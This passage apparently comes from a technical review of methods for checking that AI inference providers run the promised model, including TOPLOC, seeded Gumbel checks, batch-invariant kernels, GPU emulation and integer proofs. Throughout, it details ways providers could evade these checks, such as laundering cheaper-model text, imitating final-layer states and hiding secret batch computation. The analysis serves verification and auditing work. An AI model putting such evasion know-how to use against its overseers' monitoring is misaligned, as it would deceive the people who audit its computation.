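A provider can also run the promised model correctly, but on text that a different model generated. Suppose a customer asks for the capital of Australia, and a small, cheap model outputs "Sydney". The provider then runs the question and this answer through the promised model, which would have output "Canberra", and makes a fingerprint from its hidden states. The verifier replays the same text through the same model, so the fingerprints match to within rounding error.

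### Consistent with the model or chosen by it

A matching fingerprint is evidence that the recorded numbers are what the promised model computes for this text, but not that the promised model chose the text. Karvonen and colleagues call a match a proof of "reconstructability" and point out that a provider could get perfect scores for arbitrary text.

The model computes a hidden state from the tokens so far, and the software then picks the next token. The hidden state determines which tokens were likely, but a fingerprint check doesn't test whether the token that follows was one of them. Later hidden states depend on that token, but matching them only confirms that the token is in the text.

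Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect a provider that generates text with a cheaper model and then processes it with the promised one. A tighter tolerance wouldn't help, because the provider's numbers are correct. LOGIC has the same problem, although Singh presents it as resistant to providers that switch to a cheaper model for the answer. It catches them only if they report the cheaper model's own log-probabilities.

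### What the extra pass costs

The provider can save GPU time by running the promised model over the finished text in one parallel pass, which is usually several times faster than generating the text with that model. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the provider can't avoid the correct model's resource demands because it still has to run that model over every token, which is true of the arithmetic and the memory for the weights.

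Suppose generating a token costs 1 with the promised model and *c* with the cheap model, and a parallel pass through the promised model costs 1/*g* per token. Cheating then costs *c* + 1/*g* per token. With *c* = 0.1 and *g* = 4, that is 0.35, a saving of 65%. If the provider already serves many requests at once and *g* is only 1.2, the cost is 0.93, a saving of 7%. A quantized version of the promised model with *c* = 0.6 and *g* = 2 would cost 1.1, more than honest generation.

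The provider also has to send a fingerprint with every answer, before it learns which answers the verifier will check. If it could make fingerprints only on request, for 5% of answers, the cost in the first example would fall from 0.35 to about 0.11.

The extra pass only deters providers that cheat to save money. A provider that wants an answer to recommend a certain product would probably accept the cost.

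### The checks in INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect faced this problem when it trained *INTELLECT-2*, a model with 32 billion parameters. Contributors' machines wrote answers to mathematics and programming problems, and a central cluster trained the model on them. Contributors had an obvious reason to use a smaller model or stop early, so the validators combined TOPLOC with several other checks:

- **Choice of tokens.** The validator looks at the probability that the promised model gave each token in the answer. In honest text, most of these are close to 1 and lower values become steadily rarer. Text from a smaller model produces a second peak near 0, from tokens that the promised model would hardly ever pick.
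- **Ending.** An answer has to reach the maximum length or finish with an end-of-text token that had a probability above 0.1.
- **Choice of problems.** A seed computed from the machine's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions determines which problems it gets, so a contributor can't pick easy ones.
- **Format.** Reported rewards and other numbers have to lie within set limits, and the file has to be readable by the training software.

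The check on tokens should catch a much weaker model, but a close relative of the promised model may produce few improbable tokens, and lowering the substitute's temperature would remove some of those. The rule for endings also lets a dishonest provider end responses early. If the end-of-text token has a probability of 0.3 at some point, honest sampling continues 70% of the time, but the provider can always stop there and pass.

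*INTELLECT-2* describes the penalties for failing a check but does not report how many contributors received them. Prime Intellect counted all 37 penalties in the later SYNTHETIC-2 run as false alarms. The two runs are good evidence that such checks can work at scale without accusing many honest contributors, but they provide no confirmed case of the checks catching a cheat.

The check on token choice that Prime Intellect added for SYNTHETIC-2 uses reproducible Gumbel noise, but the announcements don't include test results for it.

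### Seeded checks against text from another model

With a shared seed, the promised model has only one valid token at most positions, so a verifier can test whether that model chose the text. *Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) bounds how often another model's choices will differ. Let *d* be the total variation distance between the two models' next-token distributions, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. If both models sample with the same Gumbel noise, their tokens differ with a probability between *d* and 2*d*/(1 + *d*). For *d* = 10%, that is between 10% and 18%.

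A provider could use its pass with the promised model to find these mismatches, correct the first one and continue from there. But if it corrects all of them, the customer gets exactly the text the promised model would have written. Song (2026) calls the original trick "laundering" in *FlashProve-Next* and treats this corrected version as legitimate speculative decoding.

Fanucci and El Hassani used seeded checks in a live training run on Reliquary, an open network that pays contributors for verified tokens. Over 11 days in October and November 2026, 161 accounts supplied 15.75 billion tokens for training a 9-billion-parameter model. For each answer, the trainer computed the match rate, the share of tokens that agreed with its own choice. It left out positions where one token had a probability of 99% or more, since almost any model would match there. The table gives the rates Fanucci and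 El Hassani measured in the laboratory.

| Contributor's setup | Match rate |
| --- | --- |
| Logits computed in FP32 | 99.4% |
| Logits computed in bf16 | 98.6% |
| fp8 KV cache | 98.5% |
| fp8 weights | 96.3–97.0% |
| 4-bit weights | about 85.5% |

The trainer rejected answers with a match rate below 90%, or with any token whose total was more than 8 below the winner's. Early in the run, these rules stopped one contributor whose answers matched as little as 58% of the time, and rejected eight groups of 16 answers. Fanucci and El Hassani don't know whether the contributor had broken software or was forging answers. A few accounts had stable match rates of about 96.7%, which suggests they were using fp8 weights, and the rules allowed them to continue.

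With a limit of 90%, a forger can have up to 100 mismatches in an answer with 1,000 uncertain positions, while an honest contributor would have about 20. Fanucci and El Hassani acknowledge that they can't guarantee they will detect a forger who stays within the limits. A tighter limit would help, but they had lowered it from 95% to accept contributors running slightly older versions of the model.

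Two other measures reduced the harm. Contributors earned nothing for mismatched tokens, and the trainer replaced each one with its own choice as the training target. But the contributor's token stayed in the context, so a forger could still influence what came next.

For the end-of-text token, they limited how far its total could fall below the highest total but set no minimum probability. In their tests, some honest answers ended on a token with a probability below one in a million. The rule in *INTELLECT-2* would have rejected those answers.

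The provider also must not control the seed. A provider that chose its own seed could generate 1,000 answers with 1,000 seeds and deliver the one it liked best, and that answer would pass every check. On Reliquary, a coordinator fixes the noise for each problem, answer and position, so contributors can't draw new noise. They can still withhold a whole group of answers after seeing it, or choose early tokens to exploit the noise at later positions.

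### Small changes to the weights or the prompt

A slightly fine-tuned model can differ less from the original than two honest configurations differ from each other. Fanucci and El Hassani measured this indirectly by comparing a model in training with its own earlier versions. The match rate was 98.7% for the current version, 98.2% for a version two training steps old, and 94.9% for one eight steps old. Two steps of training made less difference than computing the logits in bf16 instead of FP32.

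A tighter tolerance helps if the verifier can closely match the provider's hardware and software. Otherwise, the verifier needs more data. To distinguish a match rate of 98.7% from one of 98.2% with false alarm and miss rates of 1%, it would need about 13,000 uncertain positions, assuming that mismatches are independent. It would also need to know that the honest match rate for that provider was 98.7%.

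An exact hash of the weights avoids the problem, but someone other than the provider has to make sure that the model uses the weights with that hash, as AFTune does with trusted hardware. Contributors to *INTELLECT-2* compared a hash of their downloaded weights with the official one on their own machines, which protected them from corrupted downloads but didn't stop anyone from deliberately using other weights.

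Fine-tuning can also have little effect on average but a large effect on a few prompts, such as questions about one company. For all other prompts, the difference found in a replay might be too small to exceed any practical tolerance. To detect the change, the verifier would have to check answers to the affected prompts and look at the largest token scores as well as the average.

An output could also match within tolerance when the prompt contains a hidden instruction. TOPLOC detected every altered prompt in its original tests, but a short instruction that is irrelevant to most questions could have an effect too small to exceed its threshold. The verifier can lower the threshold, but it will learn more by testing questions that the instruction is likely to affect.

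### Imitating the last layer

TOPLOC compares only the hidden states after the final layer. A provider could train a smaller network to predict those states, as Sun and colleagues did when they trained adapters to imitate a larger model.

A perfect imitation of the whole final hidden state would be harmless for the answer being checked, since the logits depend only on that state. Singh makes a similar argument about student models, which learn to copy a larger model's output. A student whose probabilities are indistinguishable from the larger model's behaves the same way in the contexts tested, but it may not elsewhere, so Singh suggests testing more varied prompts and comparing more positions and more candidate tokens.

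To pass, an imitation only has to predict the few numbers in the fingerprint to within the tolerance. A tighter tolerance makes this harder and probably makes it take more compute. Alternatively, the verifier can measure something the provider can't prepare for, by drawing the random projection after the provider's commitment or by checking randomly chosen earlier layers.

### Tokens without a fingerprint

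Many schemes save space by skipping tokens. Activation-DiFR can record one fingerprint every few tokens, and LOGIC checks ten positions per answer. TOPLOC covers blocks of 32 tokens, but the 128 values it stores for each block may come mostly from a few tokens, and some tokens may contribute none.

A shortcut at a skipped token can still be detected. Later tokens use the skipped token's keys and values in every attention step, and the verifier's replay computes these correctly. The shortcut would therefore make the provider's later fingerprinted hidden states differ from the replay's, although the difference might be too small to exceed the threshold.

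The end of an answer has no such protection. If a scheme made fingerprints only for complete blocks of 32 tokens, the last four tokens of a 100-token answer would have no fingerprint, and no later fingerprinted token would depend on them. The last token is never fed into the model, so it has no hidden state to record.

Tightening the tolerance does not help detect errors in values that the verifier never compares. The verifier needs fingerprints for the remaining tokens, including any incomplete block, and a separate check on the final choice of tokens. Checking random positions helps detect widespread changes. If a provider reports wrong log-probabilities at 10% of positions, ten random checks have a 65% chance of including at least one wrong value. If only one position in a 1,000-token answer is wrong, the chance is 1%.

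### Models with secret weights

Replaying an answer requires the model's weights, so customers can't use these checks on closed models such as those from OpenAI or Anthropic. Customers also lack the hidden system prompt and usually the seed. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and see their methods as mainly useful to customers checking open models and providers checking their own traffic.

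A provider can find accidental faults with its own checks, since it has everything it needs for a replay. Developers can also check other companies that host their models. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation of companies serving Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI, in which the model's calls to external tools were only 61 to 72% similar to the reference at some companies.

Internal checks don't give customers independent assurance. The provider could offer this by giving an appointed auditor access to the weights, system prompts, seeds and request logs, possibly on the provider's premises. The auditor would have to choose which requests to replay, and compare the logs with answers that customers had received. Otherwise, the provider could keep a separate set of records that would pass the audit. The auditor could also compare the weights with a hash that the provider published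 at release.

Song proposes a cryptographic alternative that wouldn't require an auditor. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts, sampling rule and the rounding error allowed for each operator. It then serves the model as usual and records intermediate values. After each answer, it proves that a random sample of the computation and token choices was correct, without revealing the weights. Customers can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

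The sample is large because a dishonest provider could retry until it got a favorable one. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and aims to keep the overall chance of successful cheating below 2⁻⁴⁰. If half the computation is wrong, each sample has a one in two chance of missing the error, so 105 samples are enough because 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹. The system takes 105 samples from each of three pools, 315 in total.

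By default, the proof guarantees detection only if at least half of the computation or half of the tokens are wrong. Song argues that this is enough for realistic ways of saving money, because switching to a smaller model makes all of the computation wrong. But the limit is probably far too loose for text from a cheaper model, because after the extra pass the computation is correct and only the tokens can reveal the substitution. In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, at least three quarters of tokens matched even with the wrong seed, so text from a fairly similar model could easily have fewer than half of its tokens wrong. Lowering the limit to 10% would take 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the resources.

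Proofs are already slow. One with a weaker guarantee took 450 seconds on a GPU for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

Song also leaves some attacks out of scope. In one, the provider sets the prompt's hidden states to zero after an early layer. All the later layers then process zeros, which takes almost no work, and every step is correct for its inputs. In a model with 80 layers, this could avoid about 70% of the work of processing the prompt. Nobody has measured how this would affect the quality of the answers.

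## Making the tolerance smaller or removing it

If every honest run gave the same bits, a verifier could compare hashes, and a provider could no longer pass off a deliberate change as rounding error. A provider can do this with software whose results don't depend on how busy the server is. It can also keep its ordinary software and record enough about each run for the verifier to reproduce the rounding. Some methods with less overhead or more portability only make the differences smaller or rarer, but this still allows a tighter tolerance.

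### Batch-invariant kernels

A batch-invariant kernel adds the terms of each sum in the same order regardless of how many requests are in the batch. Thinking Machines wrote such kernels for the three kinds of operator that contain long sums:

- **Normalization.** Each core adds up whole rows, even when there are too few rows to keep every core busy.
- **Matrix multiplication.** One kernel with fixed settings handles matrices of every shape. This is about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library, which picks a kernel to suit the shape.
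- **Attention.** The software has to divide long texts among several cores, or a single request would leave most of the GPU idle. It usually decides how many pieces it needs, so 1,000 cached tokens might become four pieces of 250 on a quiet server and two of 500 on a busy one. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces instead, giving three of 256 and one of 232 every time.

The attention kernel also stores new keys and values in the cache before it starts summing, so the sum is split at the same points in prefill and decode. This matters most for verification because it lets a one-pass replay match token-by-token generation exactly.

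In a test with Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM and 42 seconds with Thinking Machines' batch-invariant kernels, which the company had made little effort to optimize. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large Chinese models, describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference and calls their decoding overhead negligible.

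DeepSeek's attention method uses two kernels. If a GPU has 132 cores and each handles one request at a time, the first 132 requests in a batch of 140 keep the GPU full, but the last eight leave 124 cores idle. The second kernel therefore spreads each of the last requests over several cores, while adding the terms in the same order as the first kernel. For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's library with its own and mostly stopped splitting sums between cores. DeepSeek reports that other optimizations made up for the lost speed in most major cases.

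vLLM and SGLang, another popular program for serving models, now offer modes of this kind. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether these modes give bit-identical logits on an H200. The table shows the share of comparisons that matched. "Batch" compares the same prompt in different batches, and "replay" compares token-by-token generation with a one-pass computation of the same text. FA3 and Triton are two versions of the attention software.

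| Software | Llama3.1-8B, batch | Llama3.1-8B, replay | Gemma3-4B, batch | Gemma3-4B, replay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM, ordinary mode | 60% | 14% | 24% | 1% |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 100% | 100% | 65% | 1% |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 100% | 100% | 82% | 50% |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 1% |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 100% | 1% | 86% | 1% |
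| Vosti | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A verifier that relied on the mode's name would falsely accuse almost every honest provider of Gemma3-4B. One cause is how FA3 handles some of Gemma's layers, which attend only to recent tokens. FA3 uses the longest text in the batch to decide whether it has to enforce this limit, and the decision also changes how it divides the sums, so the results for one request can depend on the length of the other requests in the batch.

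Qin and colleagues built the serving program Vosti to avoid such surprises. It chooses its kernels once, based only on the model and the setup. One computer-checked proof shows that scheduling and caching never change the inputs a kernel receives for a given request. Another shows that each kernel then performs the same operations in the same order. Both proofs assume that the compiler and the GPU behave as expected.

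Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but in a simulated workload of long conversations it was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and the ordinary modes of both vLLM and SGLang. The guarantee doesn't extend to different hardware, compilers or kernels, so the verifier still needs the same setup as the provider. The guarantee also covers only repeatability, so, as Qin and colleagues note, a program that always returned zeros would satisfy their definition.

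### Higher precision

FP32 shrinks rounding differences but roughly doubles memory use and running time, so Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast. It stores the weights in bf16 and converts them to FP32 one matrix at a time, just before each multiplication, so all the arithmetic is in FP32. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32.

With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged between configurations, compared with over 90% in bf16 for the same model and test. The tolerance can therefore be much tighter, but not zero. *MarginGate* timed LayerCast on an older GPU, the A6000, and found that four of five models took about four and a half times as long as in bf16.

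### Rechecking only the risky tokens

Rounding rarely changes the chosen token, so a provider can generate text as usual and correct the few tokens that depend on the batch. LLM-42, a system by Gond and colleagues, generates tokens with ordinary fast kernels, then recomputes them in a pass of fixed shape, which always adds numbers in the same order. It keeps the tokens that agree and goes back to the first one that doesn't. Only requests that need repeatable answers require the extra computation.

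MarginGate reduces this overhead by recomputing a token only when the top two logits are close. In its tests on five models, changing the batch size altered at most 1.3% of tokens. Until the first changed token in an answer, the difference between the cached keys and values and those of a reference run stayed about the same, so small errors didn't build up over the tokens that MarginGate didn't recompute.

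The table shows how much longer generation took than in ordinary bf16, with batches of eight on an A6000. The last column gives the share of tokens that MarginGate recomputed.

| Model | LLM-42 | MarginGate | Tokens recomputed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +70% | +9% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +65% | +29% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +48% | +24% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +51% | +50% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +72% | +85% | 50% |

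For the last model, a reasoning model, MarginGate was slower than recomputing every token. It had to recompute tokens whose top two logits were up to 16 apart, compared with 4 for Llama-3.1-8B. The prototype had to restart generation after each correction, so a version built into the serving software should be faster.

With these settings, every test answer matched the reference. But the thresholds were the smallest that achieved this on the same tests, and the reported percentages suggest only about 120 answers per setting. Even if those answers were independent, up to about 2.5% of new answers could still differ from the reference.

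MarginGate works only with greedy decoding, and it makes the tokens repeatable but not the hidden states. A verifier could require identical text from a provider that uses MarginGate, but would still need a tolerance when comparing fingerprints of the hidden states.

### Recording the conditions of a run

Cankaya leaves the provider's software unchanged. If the kernels contain no atomic adds, a verifier can reproduce the results bit for bit from five pieces of information:

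1. The GPU model.
2. The exact weights, in the quantized format that the provider uses.
3. How the provider divides the model among GPUs, in prefill and in decode.
4. The versions of all relevant software, and any custom kernels.
5. The batch size at each pass through the model.

The first four normally stay the same while a server is running. The batch size changes because servers add new requests and remove finished ones between passes, so the provider has to record one whole number per pass. If a pass mixes prefill and decode, the provider also has to record each request's phase and length.

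One number per pass may not be enough for every model. Qin and colleagues found that the lengths of other requests can affect Gemma's results, so providers of such models would probably have to record those lengths too. Cankaya mentions recording whole batches as an alternative.

The verifier doesn't always need the same GPU model. In Cankaya's tests with a Qwen model, two versions of the H100 and the H200 gave identical hidden states. The A100 and the A40 did not, although NVIDIA sells them as the same generation.

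An exact replay is slower than an ordinary one. Without batch-invariant kernels, the verifier presumably has to replay the answer one token at a time, in batches of the recorded size, because a single pass over the whole text would round differently. The verifier can fill the rest of each batch with any text of suitable length, and could probably use that space to check other records.

### Emulating a GPU's rounding

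A verifier without a suitable GPU can calculate what the GPU would have computed. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces each rounding step of a language model on several NVIDIA GPUs. The program has to imitate both the chips and the software.

In each step, a tensor core on an A100 adds eight products to a running total at once. It lines up all nine numbers with the largest, cuts off any digits that fall outside a fixed window, and adds what is left. As a simplified example, if the largest number is 500 and the window holds only whole numbers, adding 500, 0.7 and 0.7 gives 500 instead of 501.4, because both fractions are cut off before the addition. Other researchers had already worked out these rules by testing the chips, and the emulator follows them for each GPU model.

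GPUs also use built-in approximations for functions such as exponentials and square roots. These are repeatable but can be off by up to two units in the last place. Cankaya ran the functions on every possible input and stored the results. The table for the exponential function alone took up 4 gigabytes.

The software determines the order in which a kernel processes blocks of a matrix and the points where it rounds to bf16. The compiler also sometimes merges a multiplication and an addition, so that the GPU rounds once instead of twice. Cankaya couldn't predict which kernels NVIDIA's standard library, cuBLAS, would pick, so the emulator uses a catalog of the kernel chosen for each matrix shape. Building a catalog for a particular model and GPU takes minutes.

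Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B. In an attention block processing 4,000 tokens on an A100, all of the about 71 million intermediate numbers matched the GPU's exactly. The feed-forward blocks also matched exactly on the A100, L40, L40S and H100 when the GPU used CUTLASS, an NVIDIA library with published code. Most tests covered single blocks, but passes through all 36 layers on an A100 also matched for texts of 32 and 250 tokens.

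The reported emulator tests process whole texts at once, as in prefill. Matching an answer that a server generated token by token in changing batches would be a harder test.

### Where exact replay fails

Exact replay is impossible when a kernel uses atomic adds. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a large open model with 4-bit weights, was the only model in Cankaya's main tests that gave different results under identical conditions. Cankaya attributes this to the kernel that converts the model's weights back to a larger format. Switching to another kernel can solve the problem, as it did for a 4-bit version of Qwen3-8B.

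On H100s, cuBLAS sometimes uses a proprietary family of kernels, nvjet, for texts shorter than about 250 tokens. The emulator also can't yet reproduce these kernels' results, although they are repeatable. In one matrix multiplication with 100 tokens, 37.9% of the emulator's numbers differed from the GPU's.

The emulator also covers only dense models, which use all their weights for every token, while most leading models are mixtures of experts. Cankaya argues that mixtures of experts need no new kinds of arithmetic. Several gave repeatable results on GPUs, but nobody has yet shown that the emulator can match the output of one. Chips from AMD and other companies would need their own profiles.

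### What exact spot checks cost

Emulation is slow, so it is practical only for checking a random sample of records. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks have a 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The total number of records doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than the sample. If only one record in 10,000 is false, the verifier needs 32,000 checks for the same chance of finding one.

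The calculation assumes that every check of a false record detects it, which is far more realistic with exact comparison than with a tolerance. Exact checks also cause no false alarms if the emulator is correct and the provider's records are complete. But one wrongly recorded batch size could make an honest provider fail a check.

For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, checking 3,200 records of 6,000 tokens takes about

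2 × 10¹¹ × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸

arithmetic operations. Cankaya estimates that three large server processors could do this in a day at 60% of their maximum speed. Imitating the GPU's order of addition would multiply that by at least ten, giving 30 or more. For 32,000 records of 100,000 tokens, Cankaya gives a figure of about 275 processors before this overhead, but that assumes they run at full speed. At 60%, it would take about 460, or several thousand with the overhead. That is still small compared with a large AI data center, but it is more than the "tens to hundreds" that Cankaya's summary suggests.

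### Unreported work in a batch

Under an agreement between rival states to limit AI development, a data center might have to report all its computation. Suppose it reports a batch of eight requests but runs sixteen, using the other eight for secret work. The extra requests add little time during decoding, because the GPU fetches the weights once for the whole batch. The eight reported answers look normal, and the larger batch changes their hidden states only by rounding error.

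Cankaya tested whether a verifier could detect such changes when replaying on a different type of GPU. The table gives the difference each change causes, divided by the ordinary difference between an A100 and an H100. A value near 1 means that the verifier cannot distinguish the change from the ordinary difference between the GPUs.

| What the provider misreported | Prefill | Decode |
| --- | --- | --- |
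| Type of 4-bit quantization | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Attention software | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Number of GPUs (tensor parallelism) | 0.90 | not tested |

Using the same type of GPU didn't help when the verifier replayed generated text in a single pass. The ratio for batch size was then 0.98, so a tolerance wide enough for honest providers would hide the extra requests.

If a data center secretly added a request to a reported batch of eight, a verifier replaying the reported batch exactly would usually get different bits. But some neighboring batch sizes give identical results, so the extra request could sometimes go unnoticed. In prefill, batch size stopped affecting the results once texts were longer than about 4,000 tokens. Exact replay also can't detect secret work run separately between the reported batches, because that work doesn't change any reported number.

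Batch-invariant kernels make hidden computation harder to detect, because extra requests in a batch then never affect the results of the others. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose results depend on the batch size, so that extra requests leave a trace. A customer checking for quantization would benefit from batch-invariant kernels, while an inspector looking for hidden computation might want to forbid them.

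### Identifying hardware and software from text

Rounding errors can reveal a provider's setup even to someone who sees only the text. In an example from *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller et al., 2026), a Qwen model was asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "Yes" was 38%, 50% or 56%, depending on the GPU and software. With greedy decoding, the answer to a question this close can change from one system to another.

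Wimbauer and colleagues collected thousands of prompts that might produce such differences. Some asked yes-or-no questions, and others asked the model to find a rare string of characters, pick a number out of a long text, or repeat a sentence 100 times. They ran three small models on 30 combinations of four serving programs, six kinds of attention software and three GPU types. They then trained classifiers to identify each component from the models' answers. The table shows the average accuracy at different temperatures.

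| Component | Guessing | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serving program | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| Attention software | 17% | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |
| GPU type | 33% | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% |

At temperature 0, the classifier identified all three components from as few as 113 prompts. It helps that the answers are repeatable and that the classifier only has to match them to a system it has already seen. When the batch size was new to the classifier, accuracy fell to between 68% and 99%, depending on the model and component. At higher temperatures, the classifier used 50 answers per prompt.

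A verifier could use this method to check a provider's stated hardware before choosing a threshold for that hardware. Training requires a working copy of each candidate system, so the method may not identify private systems such as OpenAI's or Google's.

Wimbauer and colleagues also describe the method as a security risk, because an attacker who knows which program a server runs can exploit that program's known flaws. Providers therefore have a legitimate reason to keep their setup secret.

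### Exact proofs with whole numbers

Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the available space. A model that uses only whole numbers could therefore be checked exactly on any hardware, and it would also suit cryptographic proofs, which use exact arithmetic. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) converted Llama-2-70B to whole numbers and proved parts of its computation. They work for TrueOpen, a company that plans to use the method commercially.

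The provider divides the computation into 163 parts and commits to the values passed between them. It then proves the first and last parts, which connect the computation to the prompt and the answer, and three others chosen at random. The table gives the times for a single run on a large server without a GPU.

| Step | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Prepare the model (once) | 19,459 s (5.4 hours) |
| Run the model | 48,706 s (13.5 hours) |
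| Commit to all parts and prove five | 1,259 s (21 minutes) |
| Verify the proof | 46.3 s |

The verifier didn't need the weights. But the run allowed for at most eight tokens of text, and most of the 13.5 hours went into slow integer arithmetic on one processor thread. The proof also gives little assurance by itself, because if one of the 161 other parts is wrong, the chance of selecting it is 3/161, or 1.9%. Lim and Yong calculate that finding the same fault with 95% probability would take 160 independent audits.

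The integer model also differs from the original. For TinyLlama, a much smaller model, the two versions agreed on the most likely token at about 85% of positions. Lim and Yong didn't measure this for the 70-billion-parameter model. If a provider served the ordinary model and later proved a run of the integer version, the mismatches would be far too frequent to be explained by rounding. The proof is therefore useful mainly when the provider serves the integer model, and customers would have to accept its slightly different answers.

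The proof still tolerates a small range of results in the normalization steps, and Lim and Yong haven't shown that every result in this range leads to the same tokens. When they ran the integer TinyLlama on a GPU, four of 20 repeated runs gave different tokens. They attribute this to floating-point operations that remain in the GPU software, but haven't found which ones.

### The case for keeping tolerances

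Exact replay works best when one organization controls the whole setup or can force the provider to disclose it. Prime Intellect's projects depend on whatever GPUs strangers contribute, so an exact check would have to exclude most of those GPUs or maintain an emulator profile for every type. TOPLOC accepts several types of GPU with one set of thresholds.

Software causes similar problems. To check last month's answers exactly, a verifier needs last month's kernels, and a provider that updates its software every week would leave many versions to preserve. Wimbauer and colleagues consider a single standard setup unrealistic for large services, because providers have different budgets, speed requirements and models.

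Many providers also won't disclose their setup. Custom kernels can be a commercial advantage, and Cankaya's method requires the verifier to have them. A tolerance-based check needs the model and the sampling settings, but not the provider's kernels.

A failed exact check also reveals very little about what went wrong, because a mistake in the batch log and a completely different model both produce a hash that doesn't match. A tolerance-based score shows how large the difference is, which helps the verifier decide whether to investigate.

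A verifier could combine the two approaches by using a tolerance for routine checks and asking for an exact replay only when a result looks suspicious. The provider would then disclose its setup to an auditor for that one run, and an honest provider could show that the result was legitimate by matching every bit. For this to work, the provider would have to record its batch sizes and commit to its hidden states in advance. Manipulation small enough to pass the routine check would still go unnoticed unless the auditor also replayed some of the passing answers exactly.
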